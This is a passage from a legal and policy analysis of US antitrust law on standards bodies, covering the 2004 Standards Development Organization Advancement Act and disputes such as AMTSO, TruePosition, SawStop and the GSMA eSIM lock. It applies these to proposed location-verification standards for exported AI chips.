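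If the makers begin following the standard two years before the government requires it, the start-up's lost sales in those two years can't be attributed to a law, and all of them may count as market harm. Antitrust law protects the makers if they jointly ask Congress for a mandate during that time, but not if they agree to stop selling other chips while they wait. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers refused to take court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, even though its purpose was to change the law.

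## What the 2004 Act protects and whom it leaves out

After *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, both standards bodies and the companies that take part in them could owe treble damages. Under the 2004 Act, a standards body that follows fair procedures and notifies the government of its work pays only single damages if it loses a private antitrust suit, but the companies can still owe treble damages.

### Why Congress acted

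In 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use privately written technical standards wherever practicable, and these replaced thousands of government specifications. Antitrust law applies to private standards but generally not to those a government writes itself. In its report on the bill, *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003), the House Judiciary Committee explained that the 1995 law had inadvertently made standards bodies more vulnerable to lawsuits.

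The committee relied on three cases. Two were *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, although it reversed the sides in *Allied Tube*, describing Allied as the maker of plastic conduit. The third was a recent suit against the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM). A federal regulation required owners of underground storage tanks to upgrade, replace or remove them by 1998. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted only internal inspection for assessing tanks more than ten years old, and it asked ASTM to develop alternatives. Tank inspectors and companies that lined tanks opposed the work, but ASTM, with the EPA's full support, approved a standard that raised the number of accepted methods from one to four. After taking part in the process for six years, opponents sued ASTM and two companies. The parties settled in early 2002 and sealed the terms.

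This case supports the Act better than *Hydrolevel* does in one respect, because ASTM had opened up a market at a regulator's request and still had to defend itself. But the settlement is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claims had any merit or what they cost ASTM. The committee also gave no count of such suits. James Sensenbrenner, who sponsored the bill and chaired the committee, told the House that claims against standards bodies were growing more frequent, but his speech in the Congressional Record (2004) contains no figures. Congress found that a standards body's chance of being held liable was "remote in most cases", and was mainly concerned about the cost of defending such suits.

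Nobody seems to have argued against the bill. All three witnesses at the committee's only hearing supported it: the president of the National Fire Protection Association, a vice president of the American National Standards Institute and a safety official from Georgia. When the committee met to vote, Representative Scott asked how a standards body that was doing its job could be liable. Sensenbrenner replied that people who disliked its standards might have a cause of action. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and President Bush signed the final version on June 22, 2004.

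### Which organizations qualify

The Act amended an older law that already gave similar protection to joint ventures in research and production. The amended text, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2004), covers US and international bodies that plan, develop, establish or coordinate voluntary consensus standards. Their procedures must have the five attributes in Circular A-119, including openness and consensus, and must be consistent with the circular's February 1998 version.

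The 1998 circular lists all five attributes but defines only consensus. The Office of Management and Budget defined the other four in 2016, but the Act still refers to the 1998 version. A court could look to the newer definitions for guidance but would not have to follow them.

The findings Congress attached to the Act fill part of the gap, in wording close to the later definitions. They call for notice to everyone known to be affected, substantial agreement on all material points, and a process that no "single group of interested persons" dominates.

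The balance requirement was at issue when NSS Labs, a company that tests security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which invoked the Act against per se liability. Most AMTSO members sell security software, and only a small minority test it. In 2018 AMTSO adopted a voluntary standard under which testers tell sellers in advance how they will test a product. NSS Labs alleged that this let sellers prepare their products for the test, and that the sellers had agreed to boycott any tester that refused to comply.

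The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court to make AMTSO prove that it qualified. The department reasoned that a standards body knows its own procedures best and that courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It also considered balance critical because the other attributes mean little without it. For example, requiring 70% of the votes to approve a standard does not produce real consensus if one group holds nearly all the votes.

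Baron and Larouche (2019) thought this reading of balance was too narrow. AMTSO's lawyers noted, in Schwabe's *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO*, that sellers outnumber testers in the market as well as in the organization. If balance depends on membership numbers, a standards body that mirrors its industry could be judged unbalanced. Still, the department's position fits the Act's findings better, because Congress made no exception for a group that also dominates the market.

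The court did not settle the issue. In *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019), Judge Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that there might be factual questions about whether the Act applied. She noted that AMTSO's standard covered what testers and sellers must tell each other and did not prescribe a testing method. She dismissed the complaint for other reasons and allowed NSS Labs to file a new one. NSS Labs dropped the case that December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented the software company Symantec.

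Topic argues that Congress also meant to limit protection to bodies that give consumers a voice, at least when a standard could remove products from the market. His main evidence is the testimony of the American National Standards Institute's witness, along with passages in Circular A-119 about public needs. This is thin support for a legal requirement, since neither the definition nor the findings mention consumers. But involving buyers can clearly help. In 2002 the Justice Department said it had no present inclination to challenge a standard for robotic welding equipment, noting that buyers belonged to the society that wrote it and would be unlikely to deprive themselves of reasonable choices.

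### Which activities count

The Act covers any action that a qualifying body takes to develop, issue, revise, interpret or otherwise maintain a voluntary consensus standard. Including interpretation was important because *Hydrolevel* was about a letter of interpretation. But the Act might not have covered that letter, which T. R. Hardin, the ASME subcommittee chairman, wrote alone, without a meeting. The Department of Justice noted in the AMTSO case that protection depends partly on whether the body used the required procedures for the particular activity. On the department's reading, a body with good rules could lose its protection whenever a volunteer gets around them, even though it needs protection most in those cases.

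The Act also covers a body that uses its standard for conformity assessment, which means testing or certifying products. A laboratory that only tests products against someone else's standard would probably not qualify, because it does not develop or coordinate standards.

The Act also covers a body's patent policies, which are its rules on whether participants must disclose patents that a standard would use and on what terms they must license them. Sensenbrenner and John Conyers, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in an agreed statement of legislative history for the final bill, printed in the Congressional Record, that the Act was not intended to change existing patent policies or the way antitrust law applies to intellectual property. They did want to encourage patent owners to disclose their patents and proposed license terms, and to discuss those terms with other participants.

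Congress excluded three kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standards work reasonably requires it
- allocating a market with a competitor
- agreeing to set or restrain the price of any good or service

Only the first exclusion has an exception for information the work requires. Engineers choosing between two tamper-resistant chip designs may reasonably need to know roughly how much each adds to production cost, but they do not need one another's sales forecasts. The other two exclusions apply even if the participants consider an agreement necessary for the standard to succeed.

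Joint refusals to deal are not on the list. A qualifying body accused of organizing one could therefore argue that the rule of reason applies. But it would first have to show that the refusal was part of developing or maintaining the standard. Agreeing on how a chip proves its location would fit that description, but an agreement not to sell chips without the feature probably would not.

### What a qualifying body gets

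Section 4302 requires courts to judge a body's standards work under the rule of reason in any antitrust action, including one brought by the government or under a similar state law. The court must consider all relevant factors affecting competition, including effects on research and development. It must also take worldwide capacity into account, where appropriate, when defining the market. A body could therefore point to foreign suppliers as a source of competition.

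If a standards body has notified the government of the work, section 4303 limits the plaintiff to its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, and overrides state laws that would allow more. Interest normally runs from the earliest date of injury the plaintiff can show until the judgment, although a court may reduce or refuse it if it would be unjust. Plaintiffs suing for treble damages rarely get interest for that period, so the Act usually reduces what the body owes by less than two-thirds. The limit does not apply to conduct that violates an antitrust order issued after October 11, 1984, so the 1972 consent judgment against ASME does not affect it.

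Section 4304 keeps the existing rule that a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can recover legal fees. It also lets a standards body that wins recover its own fees if the claim, or the way the plaintiff conducted the case, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". A body that defeats a weak but honest claim still pays its own lawyers.

When the law took effect, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that the rule of reason and the provisions on fees apply automatically to every qualifying body. Only the limit on damages requires a notification.

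### Hydrolevel's verdict under the Act

The jury in the first *Hydrolevel* trial found a loss of $3.3 million, and the other defendants had already settled for $800,000. The table uses the Second Circuit's method, which triples the loss before subtracting settlements. It assumes that ASME qualified and had filed a notification that covered its interpretations. It applies simple interest at an illustrative 6% a year for the roughly eight years from Hardin's letter to the verdict.

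| | Without the Act | With the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $9.9 million | $3.3 million |
| Less settlements | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Interest | none | $1.6 million |
| **ASME owes, before legal fees** | **$9.1 million** | **$4.1 million** |

Under the Act, damages are not tripled, so it makes no difference when the court subtracts the settlements. The interest figure is probably too high, because part of the award was for profits that Hydrolevel expected to lose after the trial, and a court could refuse interest on that part.

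The second verdict shows how much legal fees matter. The jury reportedly set the loss at $1.1 million. The Act would have reduced what ASME owed from $2.5 million, after tripling and settlements, to $300,000 plus interest. But the claims for legal fees reportedly exceeded $4 million, and the Act would not have reduced them. For a standards body facing a small claim and a long lawsuit, single damages may be worth less than an early dismissal.

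### Notification instead of certification

A standards body has 90 days after starting a new standards activity to file with both the Justice Department and the FTC. Venable's *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004), a law firm's guide, gave the deadline as September 20, 2004 for work already under way when the Act passed. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Implements the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (2004), a body must give its name and principal place of business and provide documents showing the nature and scope of the work. Unlike a joint venture filing under the same law, it does not have to list its participants.

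One of the agencies then publishes a general description in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after 30 days if the agencies miss their deadline. It applies to suits filed after that date, including suits over earlier conduct if the notification covers that conduct. If the work changes significantly, the body must file again to keep its protection up to date. The agencies keep the rest of the filing confidential, and a plaintiff cannot use the filing as evidence of a violation.

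Neither agency approves anything. The House Judiciary Committee considered a certification system, in which officials would decide whether the work was legal, but rejected it partly because the agencies already had 19 years of experience with notifications from joint ventures. The committee also said that certification would take more work from both sides, would require officials to keep monitoring the activity, and might lead them to apply the law wrongly. It wanted officials to act as "screeners" and leave questions of legality to the courts.

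This makes filing cheap, but a body doesn't learn whether its protection is valid until after someone sues. It might follow its procedures and file every update on time for ten years, and then a judge could find that one industry held too many votes. Schwabe's lawyers complained that the Justice Department's position in the AMTSO case would leave the Act with little value, because bodies would have to prove at trial that they qualify. That may be overstated, since a body with clear records could perhaps win the point before trial. But it would still have to pay for discovery, in which each side obtains the other's documents and questions its witnesses.

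Filing may also attract the Justice Department's attention. Topic notes that the department's internal manual requires staff to check whether a notification reveals anything that merits a preliminary inquiry. He suggests that a body that does not meet the definition would therefore be wise not to file. The risk seems modest, since an FTC attorney told Venable in 2004 that both agencies planned to leave challenges under the Act to private plaintiffs.

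### The participants

Congress excluded participants in three provisions. Under the definition in section 4301(a)(8), a standards development organization does not include "the parties participating" in it. The Senate added this exclusion after the House had passed the bill, which already contained the other two.

The second is section 4303(e), which preserves full liability for anyone who meets a three-part test. The person must have taken part, personally or through an employee or agent, in the standards activity that broke the law. The person must not be a full-time employee of the standards body. And the person, or the person's employer, must be in a line of business that is likely to benefit directly from the activity. Section 4304(c) applies nearly the same test to keep participants from using the Act's rules on legal fees.

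In *Hydrolevel*, the manufacturer McDonnell & Miller and its vice president, John James, would both meet all three parts of the test. ASME's staff secretary, who signed Hardin's letter, would not meet it if he worked for the society full-time. Hardin's case is less clear because he worked for an insurance company that did not sell boiler parts, but the company's new owner bought McDonnell & Miller later that year.

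The third is section 108 of the Act, a rule of construction. It provides that nothing in the Act changes how antitrust law treats participants, "including the existing standard under which the conduct of the parties is reviewed". The Senate added those words too. They mean a court can judge a standards body under the rule of reason and its members under the per se rule in the same case. Section 108 also leaves the law unchanged for consortia and other groups that do not meet the definition.

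These provisions are not fully consistent. The three-part test implies that some people outside the body's staff can benefit from the limit, such as a university engineer with no financial interest in the outcome. But the definition and section 108 appear to exclude every participant, with or without a financial interest. The inconsistency probably arose because the Senate added a broad exclusion to a bill that already had a narrower one. Companies that sell the product cannot benefit from the limit under either reading.

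Suppose a qualifying standards body and five member companies lose a suit over a standard that cost a start-up $100 million. The body has filed a notification, so it owes at most $100 million plus interest and legal fees. The companies remain jointly liable for $300 million. If the body pays its $100 million, the start-up can still collect the other $200 million from any one of them. In the AMTSO case, Symantec and another seller, ESET, asked the court to extend the Act's protection to them as members. Judge Freeman did not need to decide the issue, but the Act's text is clearly against them.

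### Lawsuits the Act does not limit

The Act does not limit the government's power to sue a standards body, and both the government and private plaintiffs can still ask a court to order the body to withdraw or change a standard. Such an order may matter as much to the body as damages, because without a widely used standard it could lose most of its influence.

The limit on damages covers claims by private parties and states, but the federal government sues for its own losses under a separate section of antitrust law, which Congress did not mention. If an unlawful standard raised the price of chips that a federal agency bought, the agency could apparently still seek treble damages from the standards body.

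The second half of the same bill raised the maximum prison term for antitrust crimes from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million. In practice, the Justice Department reserves criminal charges for per se violations such as price fixing and market allocation, which the Act excludes from its protections.

The bill also limited damages for companies that confess to a cartel under the Justice Department's leniency program and then help the victims with their lawsuits. Such a company owes only single damages, and only for the harm attributable to its own sales. A company that joins a standards body in good faith and later loses under the rule of reason gets no such relief and can owe three times the whole loss. Congress had a reason for this difference, since secret cartels are hard to detect without a confession. But the leniency provision shows that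 Congress was willing to limit a company's damages in 2004.

### Use since 2004

The Congressional Budget Office predicted that standards bodies would file few notices. Topic's search of the Federal Register found 297 from August 2004 to March 2007. Some of these updated earlier filings, so fewer than 297 organizations filed. They included ASTM, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (which writes guidelines for online advertising), and a foundation that develops forklift standards.

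That count is almost two decades old, but the system is still in use. ASME updated its notification in 2018, and the Department of Justice provides model notices for first filings and later changes. Filing costs so little that its popularity does not prove the Act works. In 2004, Venable recommended filing for most standards bodies, except small ones with no meaningful assets, which were unlikely to be sued.

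Courts have said very little about the Act. Topic reported no known case by 2007 on whether a particular body was covered. In 2019 the Department of Justice knew of no ruling on who has to prove that a body is covered, and Judge Freeman then left the question open. No court appears to have applied the Act's limit on damages to an actual award.

Schwabe's lawyers see little evidence that the Act has limited liability as Congress intended. But the lack of rulings is weak evidence either way. A lower maximum award gives plaintiffs less reason to name a standards body as a defendant and reduces the amount the body must offer to settle, and neither effect would show up in a court decision. However, suits against standards bodies were also rare before 2004, so it is hard to credit the Act with keeping them rare.

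### How much the Act changed

Critics can fairly object that much of the Act restates existing law. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that courts already judged standards work under the rule of reason, and it called that part of the law a "simple codification". In the AMTSO case, Judge Freeman dismissed the per se claims against Symantec and ESET as well as AMTSO without relying on the Act. She had found no case that applied the per se rule to similar standards work, and AMTSO's standard included a plausible explanation of how it would help competition.

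Codification still has some value. NSS Labs brought per se claims, and AMTSO had to argue against them under case law that the judge, quoting the U.S. Supreme Court, called "far from certain". A body that clearly qualifies under the Act does not have to make that argument. The Act also gave standards bodies a new limit on damages and a new chance to recover legal fees from a plaintiff with a baseless claim.

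The more serious criticism of the Act is that it does not protect participants. Venable reported soon after the Act passed that the omission had drawn significant criticism, because the volunteers and companies that supply the expertise could still face baseless suits. Supporters replied that a standards body with fair procedures is unlikely to break antitrust law, while an individual competitor may well try to misuse the process. On this view, treble damages should still apply to participants who stand to gain.

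The supporters' argument fits *Hydrolevel* well. Justice Powell had complained that ASME faced a far larger bill than the company that benefited from the scheme. Under the Act, ASME would pay single damages and McDonnell & Miller would still face treble damages. The Act would not protect the defendant in *Allied Tube*, a steel company that had packed the vote, and few people would want it to.

The Act works less well for companies that take part honestly. A company is not liable just because it attends meetings. Judge Freeman found nothing to suggest that ESET had joined the alleged boycott, and she noted that it had voted against the standard. A company that votes for a standard because it thinks the standard is good has a harder time showing that it stayed out of an unlawful agreement. Such companies supply most of the engineers who write standards, and the Act gives their lawyers no new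 reason to let them take part.

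## Three later disputes: phone location, table saw safety and the embedded SIM

Companies that help write standards have continued to face antitrust claims since 2004, and three of the disputes involve features similar to those proposed for AI chips. A maker of phone-locating equipment accused larger companies of keeping it out of a mobile standard. The inventor of a safety device accused table saw makers of agreeing not to use it. The Justice Department investigated mobile operators that had written a network lock into the specification for the embedded SIM, a chip. The 2004 Act did not determine the outcome of any of these disputes.

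### A location method left out of a phone standard

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires US mobile networks to locate people who call 911. In 2011 TruePosition, which sold equipment for this, sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, alleging that they had conspired to exclude its method from the fourth-generation (4G) mobile standard. It also sued two standards bodies. The trial judge summarized the allegations in *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company* (Kelly, 2012), but they were never tested at trial.

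TruePosition's equipment sat at several cell towers and recorded when a phone's signal reached each one. The differences in arrival time gave the phone's position. This worked with any phone, because the phone did not have to calculate anything. But TruePosition's equipment had to exchange data with the radio equipment at the tower, and Ericsson and Alcatel-Lucent were the largest US suppliers of that radio equipment. TruePosition alleged that the two companies wanted to sell location technology as part of their own products.

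The FCC's rule was a performance standard. Tower-based methods had to locate 67% of calls to within 100 meters and 90% to within 300 meters, and phone-based methods had to be twice as accurate. Carriers could legally choose either kind. But a method outside the industry standard might not work with other companies' network equipment, so the people who wrote that standard had a large say in what carriers could buy.

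The standard comes from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), whose members are hundreds of companies that belong through six telecommunications associations. One of these associations, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), provides most of 3GPP's staff and office space. Earlier mobile standards had included TruePosition's method since 2004. But in December 2008, Qualcomm proposed that the 4G standard include a phone-based method and leave out TruePosition's. Ericsson, Alcatel-Lucent and nine other members co-sponsored the proposal. According to TruePosition, Qualcomm submitted it after the deadline, and the chairman, an Alcatel-Lucent employee, accepted it anyway.

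TruePosition asked 3GPP to add its method in March 2009. At Ericsson's insistence, the request went to a working group chaired by an Ericsson employee. He required TruePosition to prove that its method offered benefits the others did not, and he put off the evaluation for three months. TruePosition also accused the companies of submitting sham simulations of how well its method performed. 3GPP included the phone-based method in Release 9 of the standard in June 2010, but it moved TruePosition's method to Release 10 and then to Release 11, which it did not expect to finish before September 2012.

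### The claims against the companies

TruePosition had no direct evidence of the agreement that section 1 requires. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff without direct evidence has had to allege more than that several companies acted alike. It must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, such as that the companies had a motive to conspire or acted against their own interests.

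Kelly dismissed the complaint in January 2012 because each company had its own reason to oppose the method. Ericsson earned royalties on competing patents, and Alcatel-Lucent was not ready to build the method into its equipment. TruePosition argued that the three had needed one another because a proposal required at least four supporters. Kelly pointed out that nine other members had also signed the proposal. He cited an earlier ruling, from another suit over a 3GPP standard, that a standards body has to exclude some products.

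Kelly thought the complaint came close, though, and let TruePosition try again. The second version dropped a separate monopolization claim and better explained why the companies would have conspired. Kelly's October 2012 ruling, *Trueposition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Co*, quoted the main allegation, that the companies shared control of the decisions needed to keep TruePosition's method out, and that their chairmen therefore had to break 3GPP's rules together and in a particular order.

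In August 2012 Kelly allowed this version to proceed against the companies. Cablefax (2012) quoted his conclusion that the allegations, read together, raised a reasonable expectation that discovery would reveal evidence of an illegal agreement. He did not have to find the allegations probably true, so a few added facts about who controlled which decision were enough to expose three large companies to discovery and possibly a trial.

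### The claims against the standards bodies

TruePosition first argued that ETSI and 3GPP had joined the conspiracy by letting it happen. Both had attended nearly all the meetings, and TruePosition had complained twice to their general counsel. In January 2012 Kelly found that TruePosition had not shown that his court had jurisdiction over ETSI, a French organization whose main work was writing standards for the European Union. He allowed more discovery on that question, but TruePosition dropped ETSI from the suit in August.

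3GPP asked Kelly to dismiss the claim against it, arguing that failing to stop other people's misconduct is not an agreement. He refused in October 2012, relying on *Hydrolevel*. He wrote that membership in an organization does not by itself make anyone part of a conspiracy, but that 3GPP had made these companies' employees its chairmen and could be liable for what they did in that role. It did not matter that 3GPP had nothing to gain, or that the chairmen had allegedly broken its rules, which already required them to be strictly impartial.

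3GPP also asserted, without developing the argument, that it was not a legal entity. Its loose structure became a problem when it brought counterclaims against TruePosition for breach of contract. The judge found the terms of the agreement governing 3GPP too vague to support the counterclaims, according to *TruePosition Dodges Counterclaims In Wireless Collusion Row* (Fair, 2013). A group of chipmakers working under a similarly informal agreement might have trouble enforcing its rules in court.

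### How the case ended, and the part the 2004 Act played

3GPP settled first, and a July 2014 order released it from the case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Telephone Company*, 2014). The order does not give the settlement terms. Ericsson settled about two weeks later and announced that it had paid nothing and that TruePosition had withdrawn its allegations (Ericsson, 2014). But TruePosition's chief executive said the suit had achieved its main aim, because Release 11 now fully included the company's method. Full inclusion came in June 2014, five and a half years after Qualcomm's proposal. The settlement therefore doesn't show whether the claim was weak or whether TruePosition no longer needed it.

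The 2004 Act seems to have had no influence on the rulings. Kelly did not mention it in his January or October 2012 opinions, and he had little reason to, since the Act does not affect whether an agreement exists. The Act could have mattered later, because TruePosition argued that the conduct was illegal per se, a question Kelly postponed. TruePosition also wanted treble damages, according to his August opinion, *TruePosition, Inc. v. LM Ericsson Tel. Co*. If 3GPP had qualified and filed a notification, the Act would have helped it on both points, but it would not have helped Ericsson, Qualcomm or Alcatel-Lucent.

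Davis Wright Tremaine's *Standard-Setting Organizations Can Be Risky Business for Their Members* (2013), a law firm's guide to the case, suggested that standards bodies consider filing under the Act. The firm had no such protection to offer companies, so it advised them to insist on diverse committees and written minutes. It also advised that their employees object on the record to anything improper and consider leaving the meeting. The firm warned that a jury might treat mere attendance as a sign that competitors had an opportunity to conspire.

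Any one of these companies could lawfully have opposed a competitor's feature for its own reasons. The risk arose because they sold competing products, chaired the committees and appeared to coordinate the chairmen's actions. A delay was enough to support the claim, even though the standard eventually included TruePosition's method. If a few large chipmakers chaired the groups that wrote a location standard and kept postponing a start-up's method, the start-up could make much the same accusation.

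### A safety device that saw makers declined

SawStop invented a device to prevent table saw injuries. It detects contact between the blade and the user and retracts the blade, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap (2015). SawStop began showing a prototype to saw makers in August 2000 and tried to license the technology to them, but the negotiations failed. In February 2014, SawStop sued about two dozen saw makers and affiliated companies.

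National Law Review's *Eastern District of Virginia Dismisses "Standards Conspiracy" Antitrust Suit* describes two claims. The first alleged a group boycott, in which the companies agreed not to license the device. The second alleged that they tried to keep it from becoming an industry standard, and involved Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organization whose safety standards cover table saws.

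The alleged motive for the boycott was fear of lawsuits from injured customers. A company that sells a dangerous saw is easier to sue if a competitor sells a safer one. As long as no major maker used the device, each could tell a jury that the device was not yet practical. SawStop alleged that the makers agreed at a trade association meeting in October 2001 not to take a license.

The trial court dismissed the whole suit, and SawStop appealed to the Fourth Circuit. In 2015 Judge Agee revived the boycott claim in *SD3, LLC; Sawstop LLC*, with one colleague joining and a third judge dissenting in part. Benedict explained in the Wake Forest Law Review that the trial court had set too high a standard for such an early stage of the case. SawStop had described when, where and how the makers reached their agreement, which TruePosition had not done in its first complaint.

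According to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015), the court rejected the standards claim because SawStop had not plausibly alleged any conspiracy to manipulate safety standards. It also dismissed the claims against several parent companies and affiliates because SawStop had alleged no facts against them.

There is good reason to treat the two claims differently. A standards body can decline to require a device without keeping it off the market, and SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. In *Allied Tube*, by contrast, the steel companies voted to keep a competitor's product out of the code altogether. Each saw maker also had its own obvious reason to oppose a requirement, because SawStop held the patents and the other makers would have had to pay SawStop or design around them. A secret agreement not to license is more harmful than a vote against a mandate, because it stops any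 one maker from winning customers with a safer saw.

The saw makers asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision. Andrews and Chenoweth (2016) supported them in *Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. v. SD3, LLC* on behalf of three groups, including an association of defense lawyers. The Court declined to hear the case. The trial court later ruled for the saw makers without a trial, and Agee upheld that ruling in *SD3 II LLC* (2018).

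SawStop lost because it sued too late, so no court decided whether the boycott took place. Private plaintiffs have four years to bring a federal antitrust claim, and SawStop had waited more than twelve years after the alleged meeting. It argued that the makers had hidden their agreement, but the courts found that SawStop had been suspicious enough to investigate much earlier.

The 2004 Act would not have helped the saw makers. Only Underwriters Laboratories might have qualified for its protection, and SawStop did not sue Underwriters Laboratories. The Act also covers standards work, which does not include an agreement to refuse licenses.

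A company can decide alone not to adopt a protective feature, and it runs fairly little antitrust risk by voting against a requirement to adopt one. Chipmakers would run a much greater risk if they agreed that none of them would adopt such a feature first. They might be tempted to agree for a reason like the one SawStop alleged. Once one company sold a chip with working location verification, the others would find it harder to tell Congress that the feature was impractical. So antitrust law can also help a governance feature, by discouraging competitors from jointly holding it back.

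### A network lock in the embedded SIM

A SIM card identifies a phone's user to a mobile network. An embedded SIM, or eSIM, stays in the phone permanently, so a user changes operators by downloading a new profile instead of swapping cards. This makes switching easier, which helps customers but threatens established operators. GSMA, the operators' trade association, wrote the specification for downloading these profiles.

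The US Justice Department investigated GSMA's work on embedded SIM standards twice. It closed the first investigation in October 2016, according to MLex's *DOJ closes investigation of GSMA, mobile carriers over e-SIM standards* (2016). The second lasted almost two years, according to the department's *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter to the GSMA*. When it ended, Delrahim (2019), the head of the department's Antitrust Division, reported in *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* that GSMA's specification had become dominant and that participants said they had no realistic chance of getting the industry to accept a standard written anywhere else.

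Delrahim was particularly concerned about three parts of version 2:

- Locking: every compliant phone had to contain a function that let an operator lock the phone to its network.
- Switching: the user had to approve every change of profile, so a phone could not move by itself to a cheaper or stronger network.
- Active profiles: a phone could use only one eSIM profile at a time, so nobody could keep one for work calls and another for personal calls.

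He considered the lock the most serious problem because profiles can be downloaded without it. He accepted that there were technical obstacles to running several profiles at once but thought the restriction would discourage companies from solving them.

GSMA (2018) had defended the lock as an option that US customers would have to accept explicitly, for example when they bought a subsidized phone. That use is reasonable, because an operator that sells a $1,000 phone for $200 wants the customer to stay long enough to cover the difference. But it does not explain why phones sold at full price must also contain the lock. Normally each manufacturer would negotiate with each operator over such features, and Delrahim suspected that the operators had used GSMA to avoid competing in those negotiations.

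### Who controlled the eSIM specification

GSMA had more than 750 operators and more than 350 other companies as members, but only operators could be full members or serve on its board. An operator-only committee decided what the specification had to achieve. Manufacturers and other companies then worked out the technical design. All participants voted on both by simple majority, and a committee of operators from the board's companies had to give final approval.

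Delrahim quoted internal messages that made the purpose fairly clear. A senior GSMA executive told an operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use". Another executive listed restrictions that phone makers had accepted and said very few of them would have got through in any other forum.

North American operators lost a vote on a more durable lock. They then started a separate process in GSMA's regional group, involving only operators, to make that lock mandatory in North America.

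GSMA's specification was voluntary, but certification made it close to compulsory. Operators sold the vast majority of smartphones in the US, and they controlled PTCRB, a testing organization whose members had to agree not to distribute phones it had not certified. Once PTCRB added the specification to its tests, a manufacturer that left out the lock risked losing most of its US sales. PTCRB dropped the boycott rule after the department objected.

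### The changed procedure

GSMA responded to the investigation by drafting a new procedure, called AA.35, for all its future standards.

| Stage | Old procedure | AA.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Operators set the requirements, and other companies designed the technology | One group, open to all members, does the drafting |
| Leadership | A committee of operators supervised the work | Operators can hold only one of the chair and deputy chair posts in each group |
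| Vote on the draft | Simple majority of all participants | Consensus if possible, otherwise 71% |
| Final approval | Simple majority of an operator-only committee | Separate majorities of operators and non-operators |

Members must now explain a no vote, and an independent panel hears appeals about any part of the process. Operators cannot change the procedure without majority support from the non-operators in the approving group.

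The separate majorities are probably the most important change. If votes on a draft followed GSMA's overall membership, operators would have about 68% of them, just short of the 71% they would need. At the final stage, even a larger share would not be enough, because a majority of the non-operators must also agree. This would help protect phone makers and network suppliers, who can vote as non-operators, but not phone buyers, who have no vote unless a member represents them.

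### What the letter promised

Delrahim's findings came in a business review letter, in which the Antitrust Division states whether it currently intends to challenge something a company or association proposes to do. The department publishes the letter, which depends on the facts the applicant supplied. It also used Delrahim's letter to close an investigation, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Antitrust Division Issues Business Review Letter to End Standard-Setting Investigation* (2019) noted. AI companies could ask for business review letters too.

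The Justice Department told GSMA that it had no present intention to challenge AA.35, or to challenge a standard "based solely on the process" that produced it. The department could still object to what a standard contained, and it could sue if the procedure proved anticompetitive in practice. It would separately scrutinize agreements that members made outside the process. Delrahim wrote that the letter was not an absolute safe harbor and did not endorse AA.35 as the right way to write standards. A business review letter also doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

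Delrahim did not clear version 2 either. He called the old process "deeply flawed" and warned that an association and its members can both be liable for using a standard this way. He wrote that he expected GSMA to reconsider the lock and the other restrictions in version 3, and that the department would check whether they were still mandatory. GSMA overstated the outcome when it said publicly that the letter was conclusive proof that the department had found no antitrust violation. But the department never sued, so no court tested its account of the evidence.

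Delrahim did not mention the 2004 Act, but he relied on the same five attributes from the 1998 circular that the Act uses. He singled out balance, as the department had in the AMTSO case earlier that year. GSMA's old procedure would probably have failed the balance requirement in the Act's definition, and the Act would not have protected the operators even if the procedure had met it.

Of the three technologies, the eSIM lock most resembles a governance feature, since it was a mandatory function in a chip that let someone other than the owner restrict how a device was used. Delrahim's main test was whether the industry needed to agree on the function to make products work together or to give consumers some other benefit. Chipmakers would struggle to pass that test, because AI chips work together without location verification, which mainly benefits national security. They could defend their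 motives more easily, because the operators stood to profit directly from a lock that kept customers from leaving, while a chipmaker has less to gain from knowing where its chips are. That defense would be weaker if the standard also tied buyers to one company's servers or software.

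## Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification is probably closer to widespread use than any other governance feature proposed for AI chips. Nvidia already has software for it, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some kind of location check a condition of exporting AI chips. The Commerce Department would write the rule, but it could leave many technical details to the chipmakers. Some of those details could shut out a rival or help competitors divide the world market between them.

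The main reason for the bill is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

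### How reply time limits distance

Delay-based verification, also called ping-based verification, works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be fairly close to the sender. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result. The server uses a matching public key to check that the reply came from that chip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

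The server also measures how long the reply takes. The chip's distance from the server, d, can be at most:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

T is the total time, p is the time the chip takes to sign the reply, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways.

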